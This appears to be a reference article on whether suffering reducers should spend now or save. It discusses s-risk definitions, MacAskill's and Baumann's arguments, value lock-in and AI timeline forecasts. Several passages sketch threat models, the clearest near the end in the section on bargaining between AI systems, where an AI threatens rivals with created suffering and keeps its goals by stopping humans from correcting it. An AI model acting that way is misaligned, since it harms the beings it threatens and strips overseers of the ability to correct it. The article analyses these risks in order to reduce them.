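# Patient versus urgent strategies for reducing suffering risks

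## Suffering risks and the choice between acting now and waiting

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a possible future event or development that would cause far more suffering than has existed on Earth so far. Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, more or less coined the term in a 2013 essay, and a small research field has since developed around it. Much of that field is part of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time.

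Suffering reducers (people and organisations whose main aim is to prevent suffering, here chiefly future suffering) have to decide when to use their resources as well as how. They can spend now on whatever seems likely to make s-risks rarer or milder, or they can build up money, staff and understanding to use later, when the danger is nearer and perhaps easier to see. If they spend now, the money may go on a problem that nobody yet understands, but if they hold it for thirty years, it may arrive too late to change anything, or may not arrive at all.

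### What counts as a suffering risk

The definition above is close to one by the researcher Tobias Baumann, which Knutsson (2025) quotes in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor used an older definition with a different measure in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on s-risks from AI. They wrote of "suffering in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means large relative to the future suffering that people expect and could do something about. Baumann's *S-risk FAQ* (2017) repeats that definition.

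How likely s-risks seem depends on how they are defined. A future with vastly more inhabitants than today's Earth might contain more suffering than all of history even if most of those inhabitants live well. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, allows for this possibility in its profile *S-risks*, but adds that people who talk about s-risks often mean outcomes worse than human extinction. It guesses that such outcomes are much less likely than extinction. A probability estimate for s-risks is therefore not very useful unless it comes with a definition.

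Writers also disagree about whether s-risks are a kind of existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, treats them as a special class of existential risk. Althaus and Gloor distinguish the two. They imagine a future with 10^35 happy individuals in which some event creates 10^25 unhappy ones. The event is an s-risk even though humanity has kept nearly all its potential. Knutsson agrees that a future with both happy and unhappy individuals counts as an s-risk if it contains severe suffering on a vast scale.

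An economy could cause suffering on a vast scale without anybody wanting it. Anthony DiGiovanni, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, describes an intergalactic civilisation whose rulers force astronomical numbers of digital minds to do its computing. He cites slavery as a precedent. Apart from punishments, slaveholders mostly did not seek the suffering, but they permitted it because they gave the victims no moral consideration. The example depends on whether digital minds can suffer, which philosophers dispute, and on how hard it would be to build useful minds that suffer little. DiGiovanni thinks this s-risk is unlikely by default if building such minds is easy.

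Cruelty by people in power is another possible cause of large-scale suffering. Psychologists have found that Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism tend to occur together, so people who want others to suffer may also be unusually good at gaining power through manipulation. With stable power and advanced technology, such a ruler could inflict suffering indefinitely. A dictator who is not a sadist could also inflict suffering out of the belief, common among non-sadists, that wrongdoers deserve it.

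A conflict between AI systems could end in suffering that neither side has as a goal. Suppose one system's goals include preventing suffering and another's do not. The indifferent system can threaten to create suffering to extract concessions, and it may carry out the threat if bargaining fails. This would leave every party worse off, so each has a reason to avoid it. But the same is true of human wars, and DiGiovanni expects the known causes of war between rational opponents to apply to AI systems too.

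### Direct work and investment

Direct work is spending or labour meant to change an outcome itself. For the conflict between AI systems, it might mean training a system, or persuading a company to train one, with a "surrogate goal", a change to its preferences that removes the incentive for costly conflict. For the cruel ruler, it might mean tightening security at an AI laboratory so that he cannot obtain its systems.

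People who follow an urgent strategy spend most of their resources on direct work now or within a few years. People who follow a patient strategy build up money, people or knowledge now, so that most direct work happens later. The choice between them depends largely on pivotality, which is how much good one extra unit of direct work does at a given time compared with other times.

Hardly anyone is purely patient or purely urgent. Benjamin Todd (2020), in *The emerging school of patient longtermism*, described the patient wing of longtermism (the view that shaping the long-run future should be a leading moral priority) and found that everyone in it would still spend something on the most pressing current problems. In a podcast, he estimated roughly that the most patient might give half a per cent of the portfolio to such problems, while others would give 4 per cent. That eightfold difference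 is a real disagreement, but it is about how fast to spend rather than whether to spend anything now.

Money is the most obvious thing to save. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, does this through its Patient Philanthropy Fund. According to its *Maximize Your Impact This Giving Season*, the fund grows while researchers study what to finance and when, and it makes a grant when an extraordinary need or opportunity comes up. The fund is meant for future-focused giving in general, not s-risks specifically.

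Suffering reducers can also build up people and influence, such as trained researchers, a movement that outlives its founders, and a good reputation with governments and AI companies. They can build up knowledge, too, of which s-risks are likely and what would prevent them. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Patient altruism* uses "patient philanthropy" for saving money and "patient altruism" for saving resources of any kind, but notes that people often use the terms interchangeably. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2020) wrote a post against conflating the two because he kept meeting people who had accepted the case for patience and concluded that they should therefore save their money. This doesn't follow, because a donor who expects the decisive moment in forty years could reasonably spend everything this year on training the people who will be around for it.

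In *When should an effective altruist donate?* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill offers a useful way to judge whether spending counts as an investment, which is to look at who receives the gains. Some donors argue that a gift to the very poor earns a social return far above the stock market's, because it makes the recipients more productive. MacAskill replies that the gains belong to the recipients, who have no particular reason to put them into whatever does the most good next. The benefits spread out until they grow no faster than the world economy, at about 2.25 per cent a year. A fundraising charity is different because the money it raises can go to people with the same aims, who can use part of it to raise more. His example is Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge a tenth of their income. It estimated its own return at no less than $6 for every $1, with a best guess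 of $100. These estimates call for some caution because MacAskill co-founded the organisation, and he adds that opportunities this good are limited and get used up.

The same test applies to movement-building and research on s-risks. When a researcher trains two more, or a finding redirects later budgets, the benefits stay with people who share the original aim. DiGiovanni recommends several activities of this type, including writing up the risk factors for future suffering, learning fields such as game theory and machine learning, and promoting norms of cooperation. He reasons that people closer to the danger will know more about it but have less time to prepare.

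On this view, a patient suffering reducer may be working as hard as they can. 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 50 people worldwide were working on s-risks and reported that they mostly did research or built the movement. Both are forms of investing, so most of the field was already investing, whatever its members thought about timing.

The line between investment and direct work is sometimes blurred. A paper on how AI systems could bargain without threats is an investment if nobody uses it for twenty years, but something close to direct work if a laboratory adopts the method next spring. Direct work can also build capacity. According to a later version of Todd's article at 80,000 Hours, tackling present problems probably helps build an effective movement, so patient people may not want to cut such work by much.

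### MacAskill's considerations on when to give

MacAskill's essay is about donors in general, but it contains the fullest list of factors that affect the choice. He begins by pointing out that common attitudes are inconsistent. People accept it when an idealistic eighteen-year-old spends four years at university before helping anyone, or when a university spends only about 5 per cent of its endowment each year. Yet many people find it odd to save in order to give later, and fanatical to borrow in order to give more now. Borrowing is still an option to consider, because strong enough reasons for giving now are also reasons to take out a loan.

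He considers several factors minor. Tax relief usually favours giving as one earns, and savers may later keep the money for themselves, but a donor-advised fund addresses both problems because the donor gives irrevocably now and the fund pays charities later. Charitable giving grows with the economy (in the United States from $75 billion in 1975 to $410 billion in 2017, after inflation), so most problems will be less neglected later, which mildly favours giving now. The chance that a catastrophe wipes out the savings or the people they were meant to help also mildly favours giving now. Self-interest can favour either choice, because savings also serve as insurance for the donor, while giving early brings the pleasure of seeing results.

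The first consideration he counts as major is special relationships. Donors who feel they owe more to their compatriots or contemporaries have a reason to give now. This reason hardly applies to suffering reducers, since most potential victims of s-risks do not exist yet and many would not be human.

The choice also depends on how opportunities change over time. As poor people get richer, the best ways of helping them get used up, because people solve their own most pressing problems first. No similar process removes s-risks, and MacAskill notes that prosperity has made some problems larger. Americans raised 1.8 billion animals for food in 1960 and 9.2 billion in 2015. He also argues that when a donor expects much more money to come from people with the same values, diminishing returns favour spending early, while the cheapest opportunities remain. This applies to s-risk work, a field of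 fewer than 50 people that hopes to grow.

Better knowledge favours waiting. Donors will gain most of it without paying for it, but some comes only from funding research or young organisations now. Changes in values can favour either waiting or acting now. MacAskill would defer to his future self if careful reflection had changed his values, but not if bias or self-interest had changed them (value drift). Investment returns favour waiting, while opportunities to recruit like-minded donors favour acting early.

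He also shows that waiting can be better than giving now even when opportunities get worse on average. In his example, the best opening today has a value of 1, which falls by 20 per cent a year, but each year brings a 10 per cent chance of a new opening worth 2. If a donor chooses to "watch then pounce", the new opening has a 52 per cent chance of appearing within seven years, so the plan is worth 0.52 × 2 = 1.04, slightly more than giving at once. This understates the value of waiting, because a donor who has waited in vain can still fund the faded opening. With this included, waiting comes out ahead after five years. However, the example assumes no risk of losing the money. If there is also a 15 per cent chance each year that the fund disappears before the opening can turn up, the expected value of holding out for the new opening is only about 0.72, even for a donor who can wait for ever.

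MacAskill ends with a scoring sheet on which the donor marks six considerations from 1 (favours now) to 7 (favours later): special relationships, opportunities, knowledge, values, movement growth and the amount of money. A total of 24 means indifference, but six neutral answers add up to 23 because the sheet lists the neutral mark for movement growth as 3 instead of 4, apparently by mistake. He warns against relying on the totals, since splitting one consideration into three would triple its weight.

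He also guesses that the amount of money may matter least. Thirty years at a 7 per cent real return multiply a donation by about 7.5. But by the estimate he uses, saving a life costs about $3,500 through bednets and some $7 million through American government programmes, a 2,000-fold difference. Learning where to give can therefore matter far more than investment returns. Whether research on s-risks will lead to discoveries of that size is an open question, and a good part of the case for patience depends on the answer.

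### A comparison with four factors

The considerations that concern a saved unit can go into one inequality. It is this reference's own bookkeeping and not a published model. Waiting wins if

growth of resources × chance that they survive and remain usable × chance that they still serve the same aims × (impact per unit later ÷ impact per unit now) > 1.

Suppose a fund doubles while it waits, has an 80 per cent chance of surviving in usable form, and, if it survives, has a 70 per cent chance of still serving its founders' aims. These three factors multiply to 2 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 1.12, so waiting is better if a unit of direct work later does more than about 0.89 times as much good as a unit today. If the chance of survival is only 50 per cent, the product falls to 0.7, and later work must do at least 1.43 times as much good per unit to justify waiting.

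The inequality also applies to savings other than money. For a research group, growth is the number of capable people each current member adds, and survival includes whether anyone in a position to act still listens to the group. Knowledge is hard to confiscate but can go out of date.

Founders Pledge's *Investing to give report*, published in October 2020, weighs similar factors for ordinary philanthropy. It estimated that investing for ten years beats giving now in 70 per cent of cases, mainly because of financial returns. It treated the persistence of funds and values as the least important factor because a well-designed fund can legally bind itself to charitable purposes. That reasoning is sensible for a decade of normal politics, but it is much less reassuring for a fund that has to last through an AI transition, the period in which AI comes to do most economically and scientifically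 important work. The laws that protect the fund might not survive the transition.

Multiplying averages also gives the wrong answer here, because the factors are correlated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two futures are equally likely. In a calm one, savings double and have a 90 per cent chance of remaining usable. In an explosive one, they grow twentyfold, but new rulers or new forms of property cut that chance to 5 per cent. Average growth is then 11 and average survival 47.5 per cent. With 70 per cent fidelity to the original aims, the product is about 3.7, which strongly favours waiting. Calculated separately, however, the calm future gives 2 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 1.26 and the explosive one 20 × 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.7. The true average is 0.98, so at equal impact per unit the donor would have done slightly better to spend the money at the start.

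## Is the present an unusually influential time?

If the present is the decisive period of history, saving for later is probably a mistake. Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher who influenced many longtermists, wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. In 2011 he gave the idea its name, writing that "we live during the hinge of history." He thought that humanity had gained the power to transform itself and its surroundings, and that if it acted wisely for a few more centuries, it would survive its most dangerous period and could spread through the galaxy.

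Parfit never argued for this at length. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, tried to make the claim precise enough to assess, and found two views of history behind it. In the first, the "time of perils" (the astronomer Carl Sagan's phrase), humanity has the technology to destroy itself but not yet the wisdom to avoid doing so, and the danger will later fall. The second is value lock-in. A lock-in is an event after which some feature of the future becomes very hard to change. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of AI, expected superhuman AI to cause one, because whoever controlled it, or the AI itself, could fix civilisation's aims permanently.

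MacAskill defines the influentialness of a time as the expected good that a unit of resources can do if spent directly at that time instead of invested. Pivotality compares this quantity across times. MacAskill uses the word "pivotal" differently, for a time when a great deal is at stake, whether or not anybody can tell. A hunter-gatherer who could have shaped the whole human future, but had no way of knowing it, lived at a pivotal time in MacAskill's sense but had very little influence in the sense that matters to a donor.

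He tests the claim that people alive today are "among the very most influential people ever", out of an astronomical number who will ever live. This claim is deliberately stronger than anything Parfit wrote. If the decisive moment is two hundred years away, Parfit was right that it would come within the next few centuries, but a donor today still has a reason to save.

### The argument from a low prior

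MacAskill's first argument has three premises.

1. Before looking at the evidence, a person should treat herself as a random draw from everyone who ever lives. Philosophers call this the self-sampling assumption. Her chance of being among the 100 funniest people in Scotland is then 100 in 5.4 million.
2. If humanity survives, an astronomical number of people are still to come.
3. The evidence that people today are special is too weak to overcome so low a starting probability.

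For the second premise, he notes that the Earth will remain habitable for about a billion years. With only a billion people per century, there would be 10,000 trillion more people. If people settled a thousandth of the stars in the Milky Way at the same density, there would be a trillion trillion. The prior probability of being among the million most influential people would then be one in a million trillion. Even with only a hundred trillion people to come, it would be one in a hundred million.

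The third premise relies on the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual significance threshold gives a factor of around 3, and statisticians regard 100 as decisive. Raising a probability from one in a hundred million to one in ten takes a factor of about 10 million. In 2020 MacAskill saw only informal arguments for the two pictures, with little outside criticism. Evidence about AI since then should be counted in this factor and doesn't change the prior.

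He also finds the claim "fishy". If a supposedly shuffled pack of cards comes out in perfect order, the most likely explanation is that nobody shuffled it. Likewise, if a chain of reasoning leads people to think they live at the most important moment ever, a mistake in the reasoning is more likely than the conclusion. People have made this mistake before. Li Si, a philosopher of the Qin dynasty, urged his ruler to conquer the rival Chinese states because "This is the one moment in 10,000 ages."

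Toby Ord thinks that MacAskill's prior is wrong and that his conclusion depends mostly on it. In a comment on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), the blog post that became MacAskill's paper, Ord argued that extinction and value lock-in can each happen only once, so the probability should be highest at the start and fall with time. Laplace's rule of succession gives one estimate. If something has not happened in n periods, and its frequency is unknown, the chance that it happens in the next one is 1/(n + 2). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is about 1 in 2,000. Ord prefers to count people instead of centuries. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which raises the figure to 5 per cent, or 2.5 per cent on a variant he likes better.

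MacAskill objected that, by the same rule, the first human being would have been 50 per cent confident of being the strongest person who would ever live. The rule's answer also depends on whether one starts counting at the origin of the species, the start of civilisation or the dawn of the information age. The rule also implies that the hinge is probably behind us. If one counts in centuries, it gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance that the first 2,000 would pass without the event.

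Ord answered that he would not use the rule for strength, because a strong person born early does not stop a stronger one from being born later. He also objected that the uniform prior seems to rule out extinction or lock-in next century with almost no empirical evidence. *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* now contains a correction that makes the prior conditional on how long civilisation lasts. This removes the implication about extinction, but not the one about a lock-in that people today could steer and that is followed by a long future.

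Part of the trouble is that Ord and MacAskill assign probabilities to different things. Ord's 5 per cent is the chance that a decisive event happens, while MacAskill asks when a unit of resources does the most good. A lock-in could happen this century without anyone being able to influence it. MacAskill's question is the right one for deciding when to spend, although the chance of a decisive event is a large part of the answer.

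A compromise is to give early centuries extra weight, since people today live early if the future is long. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the most influential century is among humanity's first 2,000 or so centuries, and spread that chance evenly over them. This century then has a prior probability of 1 in 10,000, however long the future turns out to be. Now suppose the evidence is 1,000 times more likely if this century is the most influential than if it is not. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9,999 by 1,000 gives odds of 1,000 to 9,999, or a probability of about 9 per cent.

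A factor of 1,000 is generous, though, because it assumes that no more than one ordinary century in a thousand would look this decisive to the people living in it. *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* suggests one in a hundred, since the rise of Christianity, the Reformation, the Industrial Revolution and the two world wars might all have looked this decisive. A factor of 100 lowers the answer to 1 per cent. MacAskill's own credence was between 0.1 and 1 per cent, though he admitted that the range felt made-up.

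| Starting probability | Evidence 3 times likelier | 100 times likelier | 1,000 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 33 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03% | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 20 | 14% | 84% | 98% |

Two people who agree about the evidence can thus reach probabilities of one in a million and 84 per cent. Nobody has a decisive argument for one row over the others, so a donor should probably give each some credence. Even a one-in-ten credence in the bottom row's prior raises the overall prior to at least 1 in 200.

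Another objection concerns the huge future that MacAskill builds into the claim. Anyone who knew his version was true would know that humanity was not about to die out, and so would see no urgency in preventing extinction. Mogensen (2022) points out in a reply, *The hinge of history hypothesis* (later published in *Analysis*), that Parfit meant nearly the opposite. Mogensen would claim only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical. If N is the number of people from now on, in millions, the prior probability of being among the top million is then the expected value of 1/N, which can be vastly larger than 1 divided by the expected value of N. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, that possibility alone contributes 0.1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, which is more than thirteen orders of magnitude above one in a million trillion.

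The mathematics is right, but it is less useful to suffering reducers than to people who worry about extinction. The extra probability comes from worlds in which humanity ends soon, and most of those worlds contain no vast population that could suffer. (An exception is if AI systems replace humanity and create many sentient minds, but then it is unclear who counts towards N.) S-risks mostly require large futures, so suffering reducers have good reason to ask the question in MacAskill's form.

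### The argument from past progress

MacAskill's second argument does not depend on the choice of prior. He argues that people comparable to us have become more influential over time, mainly because their knowledge and opportunities have improved, and that both will keep improving. He concludes that the people to whom we can pass resources will probably be more influential than we are.

To support the first premise, MacAskill imagines a well-educated European in 1600 with money to give. This man believed that witches could summon storms and that mice arose spontaneously from straw. He could not have known how long the future might be, and his moral views included the belief that women and other races were naturally inferior. He would have done better to pass the money on to us than to try to improve the long-run future himself. The comparison with 1970 is less clear-cut, but scientists had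 not yet worked out the idea of nuclear winter, and population ethics became a serious field only after 1984. MacAskill does not think this reasoning justifies postponing giving forever, because learning will eventually slow down and each generation that waits has a little less future left to influence.

Mogensen doubts the first premise. The comparison with 1600 shows that we are more influential than our predecessors, but it is weak evidence of a trend, because it gives little reason to think that people in 1600 were more influential than people in 1200. It would also be odd for influence to grow over time, since earlier people can affect later ones but not the reverse. Such growth makes sense only if much of what earlier people could do counts as investment rather than direct spending, and Mogensen finds the boundary between the two unclear. MacAskill treats recruiting altruists as investment,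 but seems to treat shaping the values of a religion as direct spending.

He adds that a rise in the value of direct spending is not enough to favour saving. If the value of investing has risen just as fast and the two have always been equal, the trend gives no reason to prefer either. This is a fair point, but it describes a special case. Investing is valuable because it pays for direct work later. If that work keeps getting better, investing can only stay equal to spending if savings shrink or are misdirected at the same rate. So the inductive argument needs a third premise, that enough of the savings reach the better-informed people.

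The second premise also combines knowledge about preventing suffering with the opportunity to use it. After a lock-in, people might know far more than we do but have no such opportunity. We can learn little about this from progress since 1600, because no comparable lock-in has happened in that time.

### What a donor has to believe

Most of this argument compares the present with all of history, but a donor needs to compare it only with times that money can reach. Donors cannot fund the founders of the great religions, even if those founders had more influence than anyone alive. The most influential people of all may live a million years from now, but they matter to a donor only if savings can reach them. MacAskill accepts this and considers a weaker claim, limited to the next 1,000 years, which he still finds unlikely. He grants that today's civilisation is small, confined to one planet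 and growing unusually fast. Growth of even 2 per cent a year could not last 10,000 years, because by then the economy would be 10^19 times its present size for every atom in the galaxy. But these facts would also make the next few centuries special, so they give little reason to prefer this decade to one in the next century.

A shorter horizon weakens his case considerably, because the evidence no longer needs to be extraordinary. If a fund for suffering reducers can realistically last fifty years, the present decade starts with a 1 in 5 chance of being the most influential of the five. Evidence that is three times as likely if this decade is the most influential than if it isn't would raise that chance to 3/7, or about 43 per cent.

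Spending now can be the right choice even if the present is not the best of the five decades. By the four-factor comparison, a later decade that offers 1.5 times as much good per unit is still a worse time to spend if only 0.6 of a unit is left by then (1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9). Waiting can also be better, even when the future option might be worse. In MacAskill's example, the best option today is worth 1, and a future person has an even chance of an option worth 2 or one worth 0.5. The average is 1.25, so passing the money on is better. If the chance of the good option is only 10 per cent, the average drops to 0.65 and the donor should spend now.

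Some philosophers would abandon the idea of a "hinge of history" altogether. In *When and What Is the "Hinge of History"?*, Roussos, Adler and colleagues (2025) examined six existing definitions of the term and added their own, based on decision theory. They tested whether each definition gave human agency a central place, whether it bore on decisions and what it implied about resources. None was satisfactory on all three. They conclude that strong action against present risks does not require the present to be the most critical moment in history, and that people should look at specific risks and decisions. That seems right for people trying to reduce suffering too, but it does not settle when to spend, since even a very good use of money today can be worse than one that comes up in ten years.

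### Influential for what?

How influential a time is also depends on what one values. *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* gives the example of the Victorians, who knew little about shaping the future but might still have preferred to try rather than leave their money to later generations with different aims. MacAskill is more sympathetic to the view that moral truths exist and that later people may know them better. Someone who rejects that view, or who doubts that later people will care as much about suffering, has less reason to pass resources on to them.

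People who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether the present is unusually influential, because a time can be pivotal for survival but not for suffering. Suppose the next thirty years determine whether an engineered pandemic kills everyone, while laws made two centuries later determine how a space-faring economy treats its digital minds. Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive should then act now, but someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering may do better to save for the later period, since stopping the pandemic would not make those laws humane. A time can also be pivotal for suffering but not for survival, as when a civilisation is safe from extinction but has not yet decided whether its digital minds have any rights.

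One argument that the present is unusually influential, the time of perils, is mainly about extinction, so someone focused on reducing suffering could fully accept it and still wait. The other, value lock-in, is more directly relevant, because an AI system or ruler that fixed civilisation's aims might also fix how much cruelty and neglect civilisation tolerates.

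## When the outcome of suffering risks would be settled

People who accept that civilisation's aims could become fixed still have to guess when that would happen. In a 2020 post for the Center for Reducing Suffering, an s-risk research group, Tobias Baumann argued that the outcome of s-risks will probably be settled later than that of extinction risks. He concluded that suffering reducers have more reason to save than other longtermists do.

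1. People can do most about a risk in the years, or perhaps decades, before it materialises. Direct work done a very long time in advance achieves much less.
2. Serious s-risks need technology far beyond today's, perhaps the kind that advanced AI would bring.
3. That technology is arguably a long way off, so direct work on s-risks today is work done a very long time in advance.
4. Suffering reducers should therefore mostly build up money, people and knowledge until they can see more clearly how s-risks would come about and how to stop them.
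5. People who expect extinction risks to materialise sooner have more reason to spend now. (Baumann himself thought extinction in the near future very unlikely.)

The first step is plausible for narrowly aimed work. Someone in 1900 who wanted to prevent nuclear war could not have known what to fund, because fission was discovered only in 1938. At best, that person could have funded something general, such as international arbitration. Baumann notes a possible exception, since early work may help a research field grow, but a patient strategy already includes such work.

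He also named some situations in which his conclusion would not hold. Transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) might arrive soon, which would make the present a rare opportunity according to many value systems. A harmful political or social dynamic might become locked in over the coming decades and cause an s-risk much later. Near-term events might also change the odds of later s-risks through path dependence, without settling whether they occur. Baumann accepted that early lock-in and path dependence were possible, but thought that nobody could yet identify a clear pathway or a promising way to influence one. His candidate interventions were keeping malevolent people out of power, widening the circle of beings whose interests people take seriously, and improving the political system.

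He thinks the best argument for spending now may be diminishing returns, which doesn't depend on these dates. S-risk work gets very little money, unlike work on pandemics or nuclear weapons, and may never be so neglected again.

Of the premises Baumann set out in August 2020, the claim that the necessary technology is far away has lost the most plausibility since then. The first step of his argument has a separate problem, unrelated to recent developments in AI.

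### Onset, point of no return and closing date

An s-risk could be said to "materialise" at several different times. Suppose a standards body chooses a design for digital workers in 2035, after a consultation in which any outside group can submit evidence. By 2045 the economy depends on that design, and nobody can replace it without ruining whole industries. In 2060 digital workers who suffer become numerous enough to count as an s-risk. The onset of the suffering is then in 2060, the point of no return is in 2045, and the closing date, the last time at which outsiders could influence the outcome with little effort, is 2035.

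Between 2035 and 2045, a government could still have forced a change, at growing expense, but a charity with a few million dollars probably could not have. A donor who took Baumann's first step to be about the onset would have begun spending in 2050, fifteen years after the closing date. Donors need to estimate the closing date because direct work is most useful shortly before it.

For some extinction risks the distinction hardly matters. If terrorists release an engineered virus, the last chance to stop them, the point of no return and the deaths may all fall within a few months. With s-risks, generations could pass between the last chance to prevent the suffering and its onset. Baumann's comparison between the two kinds of risk is therefore most reliable as a claim about when the harm begins. Suffering on a cosmic scale would probably begin later than a pandemic, but the easy opportunities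 to prevent it might not come later.

Risks to humanity's survival and s-risks can also be settled at the same time. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that if AI systems permanently disempower humanity, they may also cause s-risks. Someone who fears that event has the same deadline for acting whether they care about survival or suffering.

In both early lock-in and path dependence, the outcome is settled well before the suffering begins, so Baumann had recognized that the two can happen at different times. There is still disagreement about how common such cases are and whether anyone can spot them in time.

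### How events this century could have lasting effects

William MacAskill now thinks such events are fairly likely within the lifetimes of people alive today, and gives his reasons in the Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). This is compatible with his doubts that we live at the hinge of history, since an event can have lasting effects without being the best opportunity anyone will ever have.

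He is answering the objection that the effects of every action except preventing extinction eventually disappear. History so far fits that view, but unpredictable change can still end, as it does when a roulette ball comes to rest. Societies have kept changing because rulers die and cannot determine what the next generation will value, and because inventions, rivals and mistakes upset their plans. Advanced technology could remove most of these sources of change.

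A government that dominated the world and wanted its constitution to last forever would first train an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with roughly human abilities in all areas) to understand the constitution and have the goal of enforcing it. The government would then make all military and police machines obey that system, and store copies of it in many places so that no single disaster could destroy them all. As the working systems learned and changed, it could reload the original to check whether their goals or their understanding of the constitution had drifted. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in a similar way, provided that each could verify the goals of the other's machines.

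Rulers might also live indefinitely. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who had uploaded his mind in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A future dictator might not need surveillance either, because most new minds would be designed, and the designers could choose minds that approve of the regime. This prospect is especially bad for people trying to reduce suffering, because many past reforms began with complaints from those who suffered, and workers designed never to complain could not start such reforms.

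The outcome may be settled before any of this technology exists. A government that is secure for ten years can use that time to secure its power for the next twenty, and use those twenty to secure another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and suggests that the American founders may have achieved it for some of their values, if the United States wins the race to superhuman AI and builds liberal ideas into the institutions that follow.

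It is easier to believe that people in power would try to entrench their values than that they could use AGI to do it. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. But a ruler who cannot reliably give an AGI the intended goal cannot use it to preserve a constitution. That failure would be little comfort if the AGI pursued some other goal just as persistently.

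MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future (how widely the possible outcomes spread) to fall by roughly a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a later Forethought paper, rates lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. Neither estimate comes from a model. A suffering reducer could accept both and still save for twenty years, because two thirds of the variance would remain after this century and the reduction might not come until the 2070s. MacAskill's figure also covers everything that makes a future better or worse, and the worst outcomes might become fixed earlier or later than the rest.

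### Whether altruists could still act at later moments

A patient strategy needs some later occasion when the savings can be used to reduce suffering risks. The literature describes several candidates, which differ considerably in how easily a small group of altruists could take part.

**The legal status of digital minds.** If companies build AI systems that may be sentient, someone will have to decide what the companies may do with them. *Beyond Existential Risk* includes the first legal and moral framework for digital beings among the events that could shape the future indefinitely. Large-scale suffering could follow quickly because software is easy to copy, and a company could go from one suffering system to a billion as fast as it could obtain the computers. The outcome would probably be settled while that first framework is taking shape, before an industry with money and lawyers depends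 on it.

Today's altruists could act when the outcome is being settled if ordinary politics is still working. Parliaments hold hearings and take advice, so a movement with respected experts and a worked-out proposal would have a decent chance of being heard. It would have almost no chance if a few AI companies decide the matter in private during some months of very fast progress. *Beyond Existential Risk* proposes writing reauthorisation clauses into treaties on digital rights and space resources, so that governments have to renew them. Securing such clauses is direct work for the present, but it would make waiting safer by delaying the date when the outcome is settled.

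**The settlement of space.** The onset could be thousands of years away, given the distances, but the point of no return could come surprisingly soon after advanced AI. Forethought estimates that sending small probes to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would take minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output. The probes could carry an AGI and small robots that build an industry on arrival. Whoever holds a star system might then keep it indefinitely, because an attacker would have to cross light years and the defender could put up dust clouds or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker came for. Nobody can test this claim about defence today, and the case for an early point of no return depends heavily on it. The distances would also make it hard for the resulting civilisations to coordinate on preventing suffering.

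In this case, the outcome would be settled when space resources are divided up by negotiation. If governments auction star systems, savings would buy influence directly, but a fund for suffering reducers would bid against the richest owners in history. It might do better to press for a condition on every sale, such as a ban on running minds that suffer. If the rule is first come, first served, the powers that launch first would decide everything, and a charity would have no way to take part. A temporary ban on acquiring space resources, which *Beyond Existential Risk* also proposes, would delay the outcome.

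**Bargaining between powerful AI systems.** Suffering might result when one AI system carries out a threat against another. It would start when bargaining fails, but how the systems bargain depends on goals and habits they acquired much earlier. The Center on Long-Term Risk explains that an AI system with final goals has a strong incentive to keep them stable, because it judges every plan, including a plan to change its goals, by its current goals. The first system that can both defeat its rivals and stop humans from correcting it could therefore create a state of affairs that lasts a very long time.

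So outsiders probably have to act before developers train and deploy such systems. Waiting until after the AI transition looks worse for this candidate than for any other. A human charity is unlikely to take part when two superhuman systems negotiate in 2050, however large its endowment. It might still have some influence, for instance if the systems act for governments that answer to voters, but a donor would be relying on a lot of luck.

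**A political settlement after the transition.** Once AI does most work, the surviving powers may agree on a new constitutional order, or one of them may impose it. Baumann mentions that a compromise or a world government might allocate power partly according to wealth. That would suit savers very well if their property survived the transition. A settlement among many parties would also leave room for modest requests. Suffering reducers mostly want others to refrain from the worst practices, which may require little sacrifice.

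A dictator would offer no such room, and an emergency could also rush the decision. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical world government that cuts the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1 per cent to zero, but permanently makes civilisation 5 per cent less valuable by making it more authoritarian. Frightened governments might well choose this. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* lists preventing autocracy after AGI as one way to keep options open. Patient donors have a special interest in that work, because most of what they hope to do later depends on outsiders still having a say.

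### AI timeline forecasts in late 2026

Several of these closing dates depend on when the AI transition comes, and forecasts of that have changed quickly. In April 2026, the forecasting group AI Futures Project reported in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company that reached this milestone would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In August, the group reported only slightly shorter timelines.

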